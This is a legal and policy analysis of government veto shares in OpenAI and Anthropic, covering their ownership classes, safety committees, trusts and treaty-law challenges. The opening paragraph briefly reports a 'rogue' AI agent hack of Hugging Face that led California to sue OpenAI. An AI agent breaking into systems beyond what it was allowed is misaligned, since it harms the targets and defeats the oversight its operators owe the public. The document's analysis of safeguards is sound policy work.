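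In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). The suit accuses the company of being a public nuisance and of deceiving people about safety (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). A state needs no memorandum with a company to make such claims, and Bonta made these four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack.

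California's memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. But the foundation's power over directors and its six approval rights last only while it holds the Class N stock, which the foundation's board may give up. The memorandum doesn't expressly require notice of that decision, although California could argue that it amounts to a change of control. The attorneys general could also sue the foundation's directors for abandoning the mission. A federal share should not have this weakness. Its terms could bar the holder from giving it up unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

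The next test will probably be a public share offering. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Companies often adopt a new charter when they go public, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive. Not For Private Gain knew of no charter amendments between the recapitalisation and September 2026.

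A government that wanted a special share would do best to get it before the offering. The vetoes would then be disclosed to new investors before they bought, so they would have little ground to complain. After the offering, the company would need to win a vote of thousands of shareholders to create the share, unless its board already had authority to issue such stock.

### Whether the foundation must agree to a federal share

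New stock with voting rights on directors needs the foundation's approval. A federal share with only vetoes would not need approval under that rule, but one with a right to appoint a director, as at U.S. Steel, would. That right would also conflict with the foundation's sole power to appoint directors.

A veto-only share might still need the foundation's approval if it disproportionately harmed the foundation as the Class N holder. OpenAI could argue that a veto over sales restricts every shareholder equally and leaves the foundation's own veto in place. The foundation could answer that it alone had the power to approve a sale on the mission's behalf, and that its approval would no longer be enough. It is unclear which argument would succeed, so a careful government would get the foundation's written approval and have the foundation give both states 21 days' notice. The government would need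 the foundation's support anyway, since the foundation picks the directors who would have to propose the share.

An act of Congress could impose the share without the foundation's approval. Senator Sanders's bill would go further and give the Treasury as much Class N stock as the foundation has, whereas a charter veto would leave the foundation free to choose directors.

### The foundation stops a release the government wants

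Suppose the safety committee halts a model because it is too good at finding flaws in software, and the Defense Department wants it for that reason. The foundation should prevail, because the government's veto can't force a release. The government could argue that withholding the model would help China, but the company's directors could consider this only to the extent that it affected the mission of benefiting humanity.

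The government could still get its way by other means. It could withhold consent to a merger that OpenAI needed until the committee gave in, or threaten the company's federal contracts. The share's terms can address bargaining over consent, but not threats to the contracts.

The company might also release the model over the committee's objection. If the committee's power rests only on a contract, the foundation would have to sue for breach, and by then customers would have the model. The foundation could also remove the company's directors. But only two of the foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, sit solely on its board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The other nine also sit on the company's board, so they would be removing themselves.

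The committee's power to halt a release should therefore be in the company's charter, next to the federal veto, along with these rules:

- Consent by the special shareholder lifts only its own veto and does not permit any act that the Safety and Security Committee has prohibited.
- The special shareholder may not make its consent to one matter depend on the company's decision about another.
- The special share carries no right to require the release, sale or supply of a model.

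Without the last rule, a clause forbidding OpenAI to "reduce access" for federal agencies could work as a command, like the investment clause at U.S. Steel, and override the committee.

### The government blocks a sale the foundation supports

The government prevails here if the sale triggers its veto, because the sale then needs both the foundation's approval and the government's. The attorneys general could argue in court that the refusal harms a charity, but Delaware's judges would probably enforce a veto that the charter plainly grants. If the veto came from an act of Congress, state charity law could not override it.

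If a buyer offered 20% more than the $852 billion valuation and the foundation still owned 26%, the refusal could cost the foundation about $44 billion, its part of the premium. That money would otherwise go to charitable work, such as disease research.

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation, presents a harder case. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise isn't legally binding on the company because it isn't in the certificate. But the foundation's directors might decide that the mission requires them to keep it. If the other project were in London, helping it could mean sending weights or training methods abroad, and a federal holder could refuse to allow that.

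No wording can satisfy both sides in that case. A government that wants to keep weights in the country won't give a private board the right to send them away. The charter can at least limit the grounds for refusal:

- The special shareholder may refuse consent to a sale or transfer only because of a specific risk to national security from the recipient or the terms.
- It must give its reasons in writing to the company and the Class N holder, with a classified annex if necessary, and must state any conditions on which it would consent.
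- The Class N holder may challenge a refusal in court in its own name.

The foundation needs its own right to sue because the company might not want to anger the government. The limit on grounds would also stop an official from blocking a sale merely to keep jobs in a particular state.

### Both must consent and neither acts

The memorandum sets no deadline for the foundation to approve or refuse a transaction. If the federal share had no deadline either, OpenAI could find a buyer and then wait months for a decision. Each side would have a reason to delay, since neither would then have to take the blame for a refusal. The safety committee might also want the government's test results before deciding, while officials might see no point in a review until the committee had decided.

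When nobody acts, the status quo continues. That is safe enough if a dangerous model is waiting for release, but much less safe if the model is already running, as in the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, or if the new release fixes a flaw in an old one.

The charter therefore needs to say who decides first, how long each party has, and what happens if either does not respond. For a release, the committee should decide first and record its reasons, because it works inside the company and can see the tests as they happen. The government would then have a fixed time to respond, perhaps 14 days. For a sale, it could have the 30 working days that British ministers get. The company would wait about nine weeks if that period began after the 21 days' notice to the states, or about six if both periods began together.

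If the holder of the special share doesn't respond by the deadline, the effect should depend on the decision. Silence could count as consent to a sale or a headquarters move, because a court or regulator may still be able to stop either one after the deadline. Silence should count as refusal for a transfer of model weights, because nobody can reliably recover weights once they leave, and for a model that a testing agency has judged to be over the danger threshold. In those cases, the company would need a way to get an answer, such as a right to ask a court to order the holder to decide. An update that only reduces a model's risks should need no consent.

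### Protection for the mission, or an excuse

The argument for combining the two vetoes is that the foundation is less independent than its powers suggest. Most of its directors also govern the company, and its wealth is mostly company stock. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant's 15-year deadline rewards speed. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study of the structures of leading AI companies, concludes that all of them put money first when it conflicts with their mission. A federal holder with no economic stake would not share these financial incentives, and investors could not vote it out.

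The argument against a state veto is that the foundation's directors might stop using their own judgement. A committee of part-time directors could easily decide that an agency with classified intelligence and full-time testers knows better. There are signs that the foundation already leaves safety to others. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

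Federal consent could also make it harder for states to hold the foundation's directors to their duties. If California sued the directors for allowing a dangerous release, they would point out that the federal government had approved it. The charter could provide that consent is not evidence that any director fulfilled a duty, though a judge might still find the approval persuasive. Requiring the committee to decide before the government does would help more, because its members couldn't rely on a federal decision that hadn't been made.

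The risk of deference is greatest for releases, where the committee already has a veto and has used it. It matters less for relocation and transfers of weights, where the foundation's express rights are limited, and for sales, where the foundation stands to gain billions of dollars by agreeing. A government worried about weakening the foundation could therefore begin with those three triggers and leave releases to the committee unless a testing agency advised against one.

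## Anthropic: adding a state veto to trust and founder control

At OpenAI, one foundation appoints the directors and holds the vetoes, but Anthropic divides those powers. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, the co-founders control the general shareholder vote, and the public has owned shares since November 2026. A government veto would have to account for all three groups.

### Class T and Class F

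The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its rules bar them from having a financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust owns the only share of Class T stock and now elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval.

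The founders' share is newer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, describes a single share of Class F stock for a limited liability company (LLC) owned by seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors.

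| Owner | Stock | General vote | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T, one share | None | Elects four of seven |
| Founders' LLC | Class F, one share | 50.1% | Can elect the other three |
| Public and other ordinary shareholders | Class A | 49.9% in total | None if the founders vote together |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Class E | Limited matters only | None |
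| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Class N | None, except where the law requires one | None |

Only Class A and Class N carry a claim on profits. Issuing more stock doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so they have more than 50.1% when they vote the same way.

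A majority of the founders decides how the LLC votes. If they can't agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favoured a merger, 70% of the Class F votes would too, and the ordinary shareholders would in effect have made the decision.

The trust has less direct power than its board majority suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Since Class T has no general vote, the trust would normally have to act through its directors to do so.

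The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. In early October, the board had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by other shareholders and one vacancy. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

### How each class can change or end

Delaware's class vote protects both special shares. The trust can block a charter amendment that would harm the special rights of Class T, and the founders' LLC can do the same for Class F. According to Lichtenberg, Class F ends once the LLC has had two or fewer founders for 90 days, while Class T never expires.

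Shareholders have long had a way around the trustees, however. An earlier charter let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without its consent, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* therefore argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. By October 2026 the charter required the trust's consent, plus supermajorities of several classes, to convert Class T into ordinary stock. In that version, loops found no override but presumed there was one in the trust agreement, which was not public.

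*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E stock, which has no economic value and votes only on limited matters, including certain protections. Neither group could then remove the trust's powers alone. But founders and employees work together every day and probably own a lot of ordinary stock, so they might well agree to accept a very generous offer for the company.

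A state should not accept a similar override for its own share. The class vote would protect the share only if the share's terms didn't already let another group disable it.

Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the seven members of the founders' LLC may name confidential, ranked successors. If those successors take over founders' places in the LLC, the people who control 50.1% of the vote could change without anyone selling a share, so a trigger that covers only stock sales would miss the change. The charter could require the LLC to give the successors' names in confidence to the special share's holder, and could suspend Class F's votes if a new majority takes over the LLC without the holder's consent.

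### What the public bought

In November 2026 investors bought 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.34 billion. The co-founders sold 23.65 million of those shares and Anthropic issued the rest, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting Class N stock in a private sale.

Public shareholders got a claim on profits and very little control. Anthropic warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or director elections. It also said it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's governance requirements.

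Investors also knew that governments could hurt the business. Mowshowitz covers part of the filing under the heading "Someone Might Sue or Regulate Anthropic", and the June export order had already forced the company to withdraw two models. But those are actions from outside the company. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic described the trust, the founders' votes and the directors' duty to balance profit with a public purpose, but did not mention a government veto over its decisions.

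How much a new veto would cost these shareholders depends on what triggers it. A veto over changes of control would cost them little, because they never had much prospect of selling to a buyer whom the founders and the trust opposed. A veto over releases could cost them far more, because investors paid for growth that depends on new models. Anthropic could survive a delayed launch, since it expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales and, according to Zinner, had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 30.

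If a veto lowered Anthropic's share price by even 1% from its November 20 close of $88.91, the 980 million shares sold in the offering would lose about $870 million in value.

### Creating the veto after the listing

Anthropic would normally need a charter amendment to create a special share. The board would have to propose it, so the four directors chosen by the trust could block it. A majority of the general vote would then have to approve it, and the founders' LLC has enough votes to pass or block it alone.

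The amendment might also need separate class votes:

- The trust would have one if the amendment harmed Class T's special rights. A veto over selling the company probably would not, because the trust would still elect the same directors.
- The founders' LLC would have one if the amendment harmed Class F, for example by cutting its 50.1%. A share with no general vote would leave that percentage unchanged.
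- Employees would have one if the amendment affected a matter on which Class E votes.
- Public shareholders would probably have none, since each Class A share would still have one vote. The *Fox/Snap* ruling makes it hard to claim a class vote because a change has made the stock less valuable.

Giving the government a director, as at U.S. Steel, would be harder. If Anthropic added an eighth seat for the government, the trust would elect four of eight directors and lose its majority. Adding a ninth seat for the trust would restore the majority but require another change to the board. A nonvoting government observer would avoid the problem.

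If the board has blank-check authority to issue preferred stock, four directors could create the special share without a shareholder vote. The trust elects four directors, so its appointees could do this against the founders' wishes, perhaps to let the government block a sale that the founders wanted. The founders would probably sue, and Delaware judges are suspicious of boards that issue stock mainly to frustrate a shareholder vote. A government that expects to hold its share for decades would do better to get the founders' written consent.

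Federal securities rules would require Anthropic to disclose the new share. A listed company generally has four business days to report an amendment to its charter or a material change in its shareholders' rights. If shareholders voted on the share at a meeting, they would first get a proxy statement explaining the proposal. If the charter let the founders approve the share in writing without a meeting, the other voting shareholders would get an information statement at least 20 days before the approval took effect. Nasdaq has a rule against using new stock to reduce existing shareholders' voting rights. A share that carries only vetoes may not break that rule, but Anthropic's lawyers would want to consult the exchange first.

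Disclosure would let investors sell, but it would not restore the terms on which they bought. Anthropic, by contrast, asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' share class before the flotation, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, so everyone who bought in November could read about it first. A shareholder who bought at $83 without warning of a government veto has a stronger complaint. The board could answer it by getting something valuable in return for the veto, such as a long federal contract, and by asking Class A holders for a separate vote even if the law didn't require one.

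Congress could impose the share without any of these votes. The founders, large investors and a large number of public shareholders might then bring takings claims.

### A foreign offer for control

A foreign technology group that wanted to control Anthropic could not do so by buying shares on the stock market. Even with every Class A share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote. If it also took over the founders' LLC, it could elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four. To control the company, it would need either the trust's cooperation or a merger that removed both special classes.

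A merger would go to the board first. If all seven directors voted, it would need four votes to pass, so the four chosen by the trust could block it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could weigh the price against the danger of giving the buyer Anthropic's models.

The trust would probably learn of the plan before it was final. According to loops, the charter in force in October required Anthropic to notify the trust before a majority of the shares changed hands or the company transferred a sufficiently capable model. The notice requirement did not give the trust a veto, but the trust could use the time to replace a director who favoured the deal with one who opposed it. It might not have long. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* explains that an earlier charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting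 power.

The trust might also have a direct vote if the merger cancelled its Class T share. That would depend on whether the terms of Class T mentioned mergers, as it did for the preferred shareholders in the *Avatex* case.

If the board approved the merger, the founders would decide next. Four of the seven could use the LLC's 50.1% to approve or defeat it. If one founder had left and the other six split evenly, the Class A shareholders would decide.

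The state would decide last, and because the buyer is foreign, it can already veto the purchase through CFIUS and the president. A special share would let the government block the deal without making the findings that section 721 requires. Otherwise, the share would mostly add another review to a deal that the trust's directors, the founders and the president could each stop. To avoid this duplication, the charter could treat CFIUS clearance as the shareholder's consent to that purchase, subject to the same conditions.

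The special share would matter more if the company's internal barriers to a sale all failed at once. For example, the founders might accept a very high price and persuade the employees to help them overrule the trust. CFIUS could still stop a sale to a foreign buyer, but it might have no power over an American buyer with weak security or close ties to a foreign government. Antitrust regulators could review the sale's effect on competition, but a veto over changes of control would let the government refuse the buyer on security grounds.

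### Where the veto adds protection

The same comparison can be made for the other triggers, using the trust's notice rights as they stood just before the listing.

| Decision | Existing block | What a state veto would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a foreign buyer | Board, founders, CFIUS | Little |
| Sale to an American buyer | Board, founders | A refusal on security grounds |
| Transfer of weights abroad | Board, after notice to the trust; export law in some cases | A consent rule for every covered transfer |
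| Release of a dangerous model | Management and board | An outside refusal before launch |
| Moving the legal seat abroad | Board, founders | A block that does not depend on the founders |
| Moving research staff abroad | Management and board | Consent above a set threshold |

The clearest gap concerns transfers of model weights. The trust's right to notice is useful because someone outside management learns that a capable model is about to leave the company. A government could ask for the same notice at the same time, with little extra work for the company. It would also get a right to refuse the transfer, whereas the trust has to persuade or replace directors while the transfer is pending.

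A state veto over releases is less straightforward. The trustees don't approve individual models, so the veto would not duplicate their decisions, as it might those of OpenAI's safety committee. But it would make a government office the only body outside Anthropic's board and management with a formal right to stop a launch, and neither the trust nor the founders could overrule that office if it made poor decisions. This is a good reason to limit the veto to models that a testing agency has advised against releasing.

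The veto over sales would become more important if Class F ended, because Class A holders would then hold the entire general vote. A buyer with a majority of Class A could elect three directors and approve a merger at a shareholder meeting. The trust's directors would be the main obstacle within the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

More voting stock could also come onto the market. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. Their Class N stock has no general vote, but it generally converts to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. A company that bought both stakes would own 28% of Anthropic and a larger percentage of the Class A votes, because the remaining Class N stock would still have no vote. The founders could outvote that buyer today,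 but without Class F the buyer might need only a few allies to win. The government's veto should therefore have no expiry date tied to the founders' share, even if it duplicates their power for now.

### Trustees with government backgrounds

Several trustees already know government well. Lichtenberg lists Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and member of JASON, which advises the government on national security. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he was not among the four trustees in October.

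Trustees with national security experience could make the trust stronger, and Anthropic lists this among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust. Someone who has worked with security agencies can better judge whether an official is giving a serious warning or just wants a favour. These trustees could also choose directors who can question the government's evidence, which would help if a special share led to regular disputes over consent.

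They could also weaken it. A trustee who hopes to return to public office may not want to oppose an administration. Experience in government also doesn't replace knowledge of how a model might go wrong. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If its directors rely on the state to judge technical danger, and the state relies on Anthropic's tests, neither provides much of an independent check.

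I would worry less about former officials than about the government influencing who becomes a trustee.

Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and each trustee serves a renewable one-year term. An official who could trade consent to a merger for a friendly appointment might therefore change the trust's majority within a year. The special share's terms should forbid the holder from making its consent depend on who becomes a trustee or director. They could also bar serving officials and anyone who has worked for the holder in the previous two years from being trustees.

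A state veto could protect the trust more directly if the founders and employees needed the government's consent to overrule it. The trustees could then oppose a sale or a risky release with less fear of losing their powers. But the government would decide whether the trust survived any serious dispute with the founders. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, the trustees would have reason to fear that an official might let the founders overrule them in return for looser limits on that use.

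The government doesn't need that power to protect national security. If the founders and employees overruled the trust in order to sell the company, the holder could still veto the sale. The charter could instead require Anthropic to tell the holder and the public about any attempt to overrule the trust, perhaps 30 days before it took effect. That would give the trustees time to go to court and the holder time to prepare for a sale or transfer that the trust had been blocking.

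## Challenges under investment treaties, WTO rules and EU law

A special share would restrict every shareholder in an American AI developer, including the foreign funds and companies that own stock. Some of these foreign investors, unlike American shareholders, can bring a claim against the US government before an international tribunal under an investment treaty between their country and the United States. If the investor wins, the government normally has to pay compensation but can keep its veto.

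At the World Trade Organization (WTO), only another government can complain, and a government that loses must change the measure or face trade retaliation. EU law is stricter, because a member state that loses in the EU's highest court has to rewrite or abolish its special share. EU law would bind France or Germany if either wanted a special share in a domestic developer, but it would not bind the United States.

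### Expropriation and fair treatment

A state that seizes a company expropriates it directly. In an indirect expropriation, the investor still formally owns the investment but loses most of its value or control over it. Tribunals ask whether there has been a "substantial deprivation". Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a legal analysis of the Dutch order against Nexperia, collects rulings on how this test applies to interference with a company's management. Replacing managers, running daily operations, or depriving a company of all or part of its control can qualify. A short list of vetoes would rarely go that far, because shareholders could still vote, collect dividends and sell their stock.

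Fair and equitable treatment is easier for an investor to invoke. It covers arbitrary decisions and unfair procedures. Under many treaties, it also covers changes that defeat expectations an investor reasonably based on the law at the time. An investor who bought before the veto existed therefore has a better claim than one who could have read about it in the charter. But tribunals accept that laws change, and a breach of national law does not by itself breach the standard. According to Wolters Kluwer, one tribunal required something like "a blatant disregard of the applicable law".

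Many treaties also require a state to treat foreign investors no worse than its own in similar circumstances (national treatment). A veto over any buyer with poor security is easier to defend under this rule than a veto that applies only to foreign buyers.

A recent Danish case shows that a security measure can be lawful and still require compensation. In 2023 Denmark's cybersecurity agency ordered the telecoms company TDC Net to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from a central network. In June 2026 a Danish appeal court held that the agency had legal authority for the order but that the order amounted to expropriation, according to B.T.'s *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr* (2026). TDC had asked for 195 million kroner plus interest, but the court awarded 80 million (about $12 million) because the company's estimate of its loss was too uncertain.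 This was a domestic case about equipment the company had to replace. A shareholder in an AI developer would find it even harder to calculate the price of a merger that did not take place.

### Canada's security review

Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, helped fund a new mobile operator in Canada when the government wanted more competition. Canada's foreign ownership rules kept Global Telecom from holding a majority of the votes. After Canada relaxed those rules for smaller operators in 2012, the company applied to take voting control, and the government began a national security review. Global Telecom withdrew its application the following year and later sold its stake.

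Global Telecom Holdings claimed $1.8 billion from Canada, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Global Telecom Holdings S.A.E. v. Government of Canada*. It argued that Canada had kept changing the rules to the company's disadvantage and had treated it worse than Canadian investors. The tribunal dismissed the whole case in March 2020. IISD's *All claims dismissed in telecommunications case against Canada* (2020) explains that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the national treatment claim and rejected the others on their merits.

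Canada also argued that the tribunal could not examine the security review. The tribunal disagreed but dismissed the claims, and a later committee refused to annul either decision, according to IAReporter's *Global Telecom Holding v. Canada award withstands annulment bids by both parties*. A government therefore can't assume that citing security will prevent a tribunal from examining its decision, but it can still win if it follows a procedure set out in law. The holder of a special share would be in a similar position when reviewing a foreign bid, provided the charter set out the procedure before the bid arrived.

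### One cancelled contract and two security clauses

Many investment treaties have a security exception, which excuses measures a state takes to protect its essential security interests. The wording of the exception can decide a case, as it did when investors sued India under two treaties over the same decision.

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to the company Devas for internet services. Antrix ended the contract in 2011 after a cabinet committee cited essential security interests. Three Mauritian shareholders in Devas brought a claim, according to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018). The India-Mauritius treaty protected any action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests".

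India wanted part of the spectrum for its armed forces and part for other public uses. By a majority, the tribunal attributed 60% of the spectrum to military needs and excused the cancellation to that extent. It treated the loss of the other 40% as an expropriation and found a breach of fair and equitable treatment. According to Millennium Post's *Devas-Antrix deal*, the Indian government said its liability was limited to 40% of the investment's value.

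Deutsche Telekom, a German shareholder in Devas, sued India under its treaty with Germany, which allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security interests. According to IISD, the tribunal did not require an emergency or proof that cancelling the contract was India's only option. But India still had to show that its security required the cancellation. It failed because its decision mixed military needs with other public needs, so the exception did not excuse any part of the cancellation.

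These rulings suggest that putting industrial policy into a special share is risky. A tribunal like the one in the Mauritian case might excuse the U.S. government's veto over moving U.S. Steel's legal seat abroad, but not the clause that sets a floor on the company's steel prices. The government would be in a weaker position under the German treaty's wording, because it would have to justify each veto and might fail to do so if its reasons were mixed. A government that wants to protect jobs as well as model weights would be safer protecting the jobs in a separate contract, with separate reasons.

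### When the state decides for itself

Both clauses in the Devas cases let a tribunal test the government's security argument. A self-judging clause instead covers measures that the state itself "considers necessary". Newer treaties increasingly use this wording, according to Freshfields.

The first publicly known investment award on such wording came in a dispute between American investors and Colombia, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia*. Colombian prosecutors had started proceedings to seize a property development as part of their fight against organised crime. The investors sued under the US–Colombia trade agreement. A footnote in that agreement provides that if a state invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

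Colombia raised the essential security exception only in its last main written submission. The investors objected that this was too late and unfair, according to IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception*. The tribunal let Colombia rely on the exception and dismissed the entire case in 2024. Even with the footnote, it checked whether Colombia had invoked the exception in good faith.

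A good-faith test is much easier for a government to pass than a necessity test. A government that blocks a sale because the buyer's engineers have ties to a foreign army would almost certainly pass, even if the tribunal thought a milder condition would have worked. It might fail if emails showed that its real aim was to help a rival bidder. Written reasons from the time of the decision would therefore help a government prove its good faith, though they could also reveal an improper motive.

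### Huawei and Wingtech

Huawei's claim against Sweden could produce a ruling closer to the AI case. Sweden's telecoms regulator required bidders for 5G licences to use no new Huawei equipment and to remove existing Huawei equipment from their older networks by 2025. Huawei sued in 2022 under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden, alleging indirect expropriation and breaches of national treatment and fair treatment. UNCTAD's *Sweden* lists the case as pending, with Huawei seeking 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million).

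The hearing ended in December 2024 (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8*, 2024). Earlier that year, the tribunal had indicated that any latitude Sweden had under EU law would not by itself settle the treaty claim (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6*, 2024). A European government could thus comply with EU law and still owe a Chinese investor money. The result also matters to other governments. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* lists restrictions on Huawei in Sweden, the Czech Republic, Britain and Poland, and reports that Huawei threatened arbitration against most of these states.

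Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, is seeking about $8 billion from the Netherlands. Under the treaty between the Netherlands and China, an investor must spend six months trying to settle before starting arbitration. Wingtech gave notice in October 2025. The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* reports that Wingtech sought arbitration in January 2026, but IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) reported in May that the company still intended to start it.

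Wolters Kluwer considers three claims Wingtech could bring under the investment treaty. An expropriation claim looks doubtful because, at the time of the analysis, the minister had not used the order to block or reverse any decision. A fair treatment claim is more promising because the order stretched the usual meaning of the 1952 emergency law. However, that law was already in force when Wingtech invested, so a reasonable investor could have foreseen some use of it. The treaty also guarantees that investors may move their capital out of the country. A tribunal in another case applied such a guarantee to physical assets, and Wingtech could argue that this one covers machinery and intellectual property.

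The last claim matters most for an AI share, because a veto over sending weights abroad restricts the transfer of intellectual property. A foreign parent company could argue that its home country's investment treaty entitles it to transfer the weights there.

The treaty contains no security exception, so the Netherlands would have to rely on necessity, a defence in general international law. To use it, a state must show a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to protect that interest. Wolters Kluwer notes that China's later export restrictions may have shown how serious the danger was. But China could have caused the same disruption without the order, so it is unclear whether the order was the only way to protect Dutch interests.

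Wingtech would also have to separate the minister's order from the court rulings that took away its votes. A state can be liable for what its courts do, but usually only if the proceedings were seriously unfair. Legal experts quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* doubt that Wingtech will recover the full amount. If Wingtech had agreed to a special share when it bought Nexperia, its claim would be much weaker.

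### Two investors in one American developer

Suppose a fund from Singapore and a fund from the United Arab Emirates each own 1% of an American developer worth $800 billion. Congress then requires the developer to issue a special share with vetoes over changes of control and transfers of model weights abroad. The developer's share price falls 3%, so each fund's stake loses $240 million in value.

The Singaporean fund can bring a treaty claim. The free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore, in force since 2004, protects investments, including shares, and allows investors to take the other government to arbitration. The UAE has no investment treaty with the United States, so its fund can't bring a treaty claim, but the fund could still sue in an American court, for example under the Takings Clause.

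The Singaporean fund's expropriation claim would probably fail before a tribunal had to consider the security clause. The fund still has 97% of the value of its investment and all its votes. The two governments also agreed, in letters accompanying the treaty, that non-discriminatory rules protecting public welfare amount to indirect expropriation only in rare cases.

Its fair treatment claim would be difficult too. The agreement ties fair treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law, which many tribunals read as forbidding only serious misconduct. It would be hard to call a public debate in Congress, followed by a law with listed triggers and a right of appeal, serious misconduct. The US government would also argue that the company suffered the loss, and that a shareholder can't claim for it merely because its shares lost value.

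National treatment might give the fund its best claim, but only on different facts. If the government refused to let it raise its stake to 30% but allowed a similar American fund to do so, it could argue discrimination. The government would answer that the two funds were not in similar circumstances because one belonged to a foreign state or had partners in a third country.

The security exception would probably defeat any claim that got this far. Like Colombia's, the agreement covers measures that a party "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. It lacks the footnote requiring tribunals to accept the exception, so the tribunal would have at least as much room to test good faith as the one in the Colombian case. A refusal meant to keep frontier models away from a hostile state would easily pass that test, but one whose only recorded reason was to keep a headquarters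 in Ohio might not.

| Question | Singaporean fund | UAE fund |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a treaty that allows a claim? | Yes | No |
| Does a 3% loss amount to expropriation? | Almost certainly not | No treaty claim to decide |
| Could unequal treatment support a claim? | Yes, if the holder refused it and allowed a similar American investor | No treaty claim to decide |
| Would the security exception defeat the claim? | Probably, if the government acted in good faith | The question doesn't arise |

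The UAE fund might move its AI shares into a Singaporean subsidiary to gain treaty protection. The United States could refuse that protection if the subsidiary belonged to outsiders and had no substantial business in Singapore. It could also argue that a fund moving its shares now would be too late, because the proposals of 2026 had already made a dispute foreseeable. In 2015, a tribunal refused for this reason to hear Philip Morris's case against Australia over plain cigarette packaging. The company had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when the dispute was already foreseeable.

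### What WTO rules cover

The UAE government could instead complain at the WTO, but few of a special share's vetoes would breach WTO rules. The main relevant agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), protects foreign services and the foreign companies that supply them, so it has little to do with limits on an American company's own releases.

A veto over changes of control is the power most exposed to challenge. GATS covers services supplied through a commercial presence in another country, which includes acquiring a company there. In sectors it has opened, a country may not cap foreign shareholdings or, in general, treat foreign suppliers worse than its own. The United States opened most computer services in the 1990s. Whether that commitment covers a frontier model is open to argument, since nobody had such a product in mind at the time.

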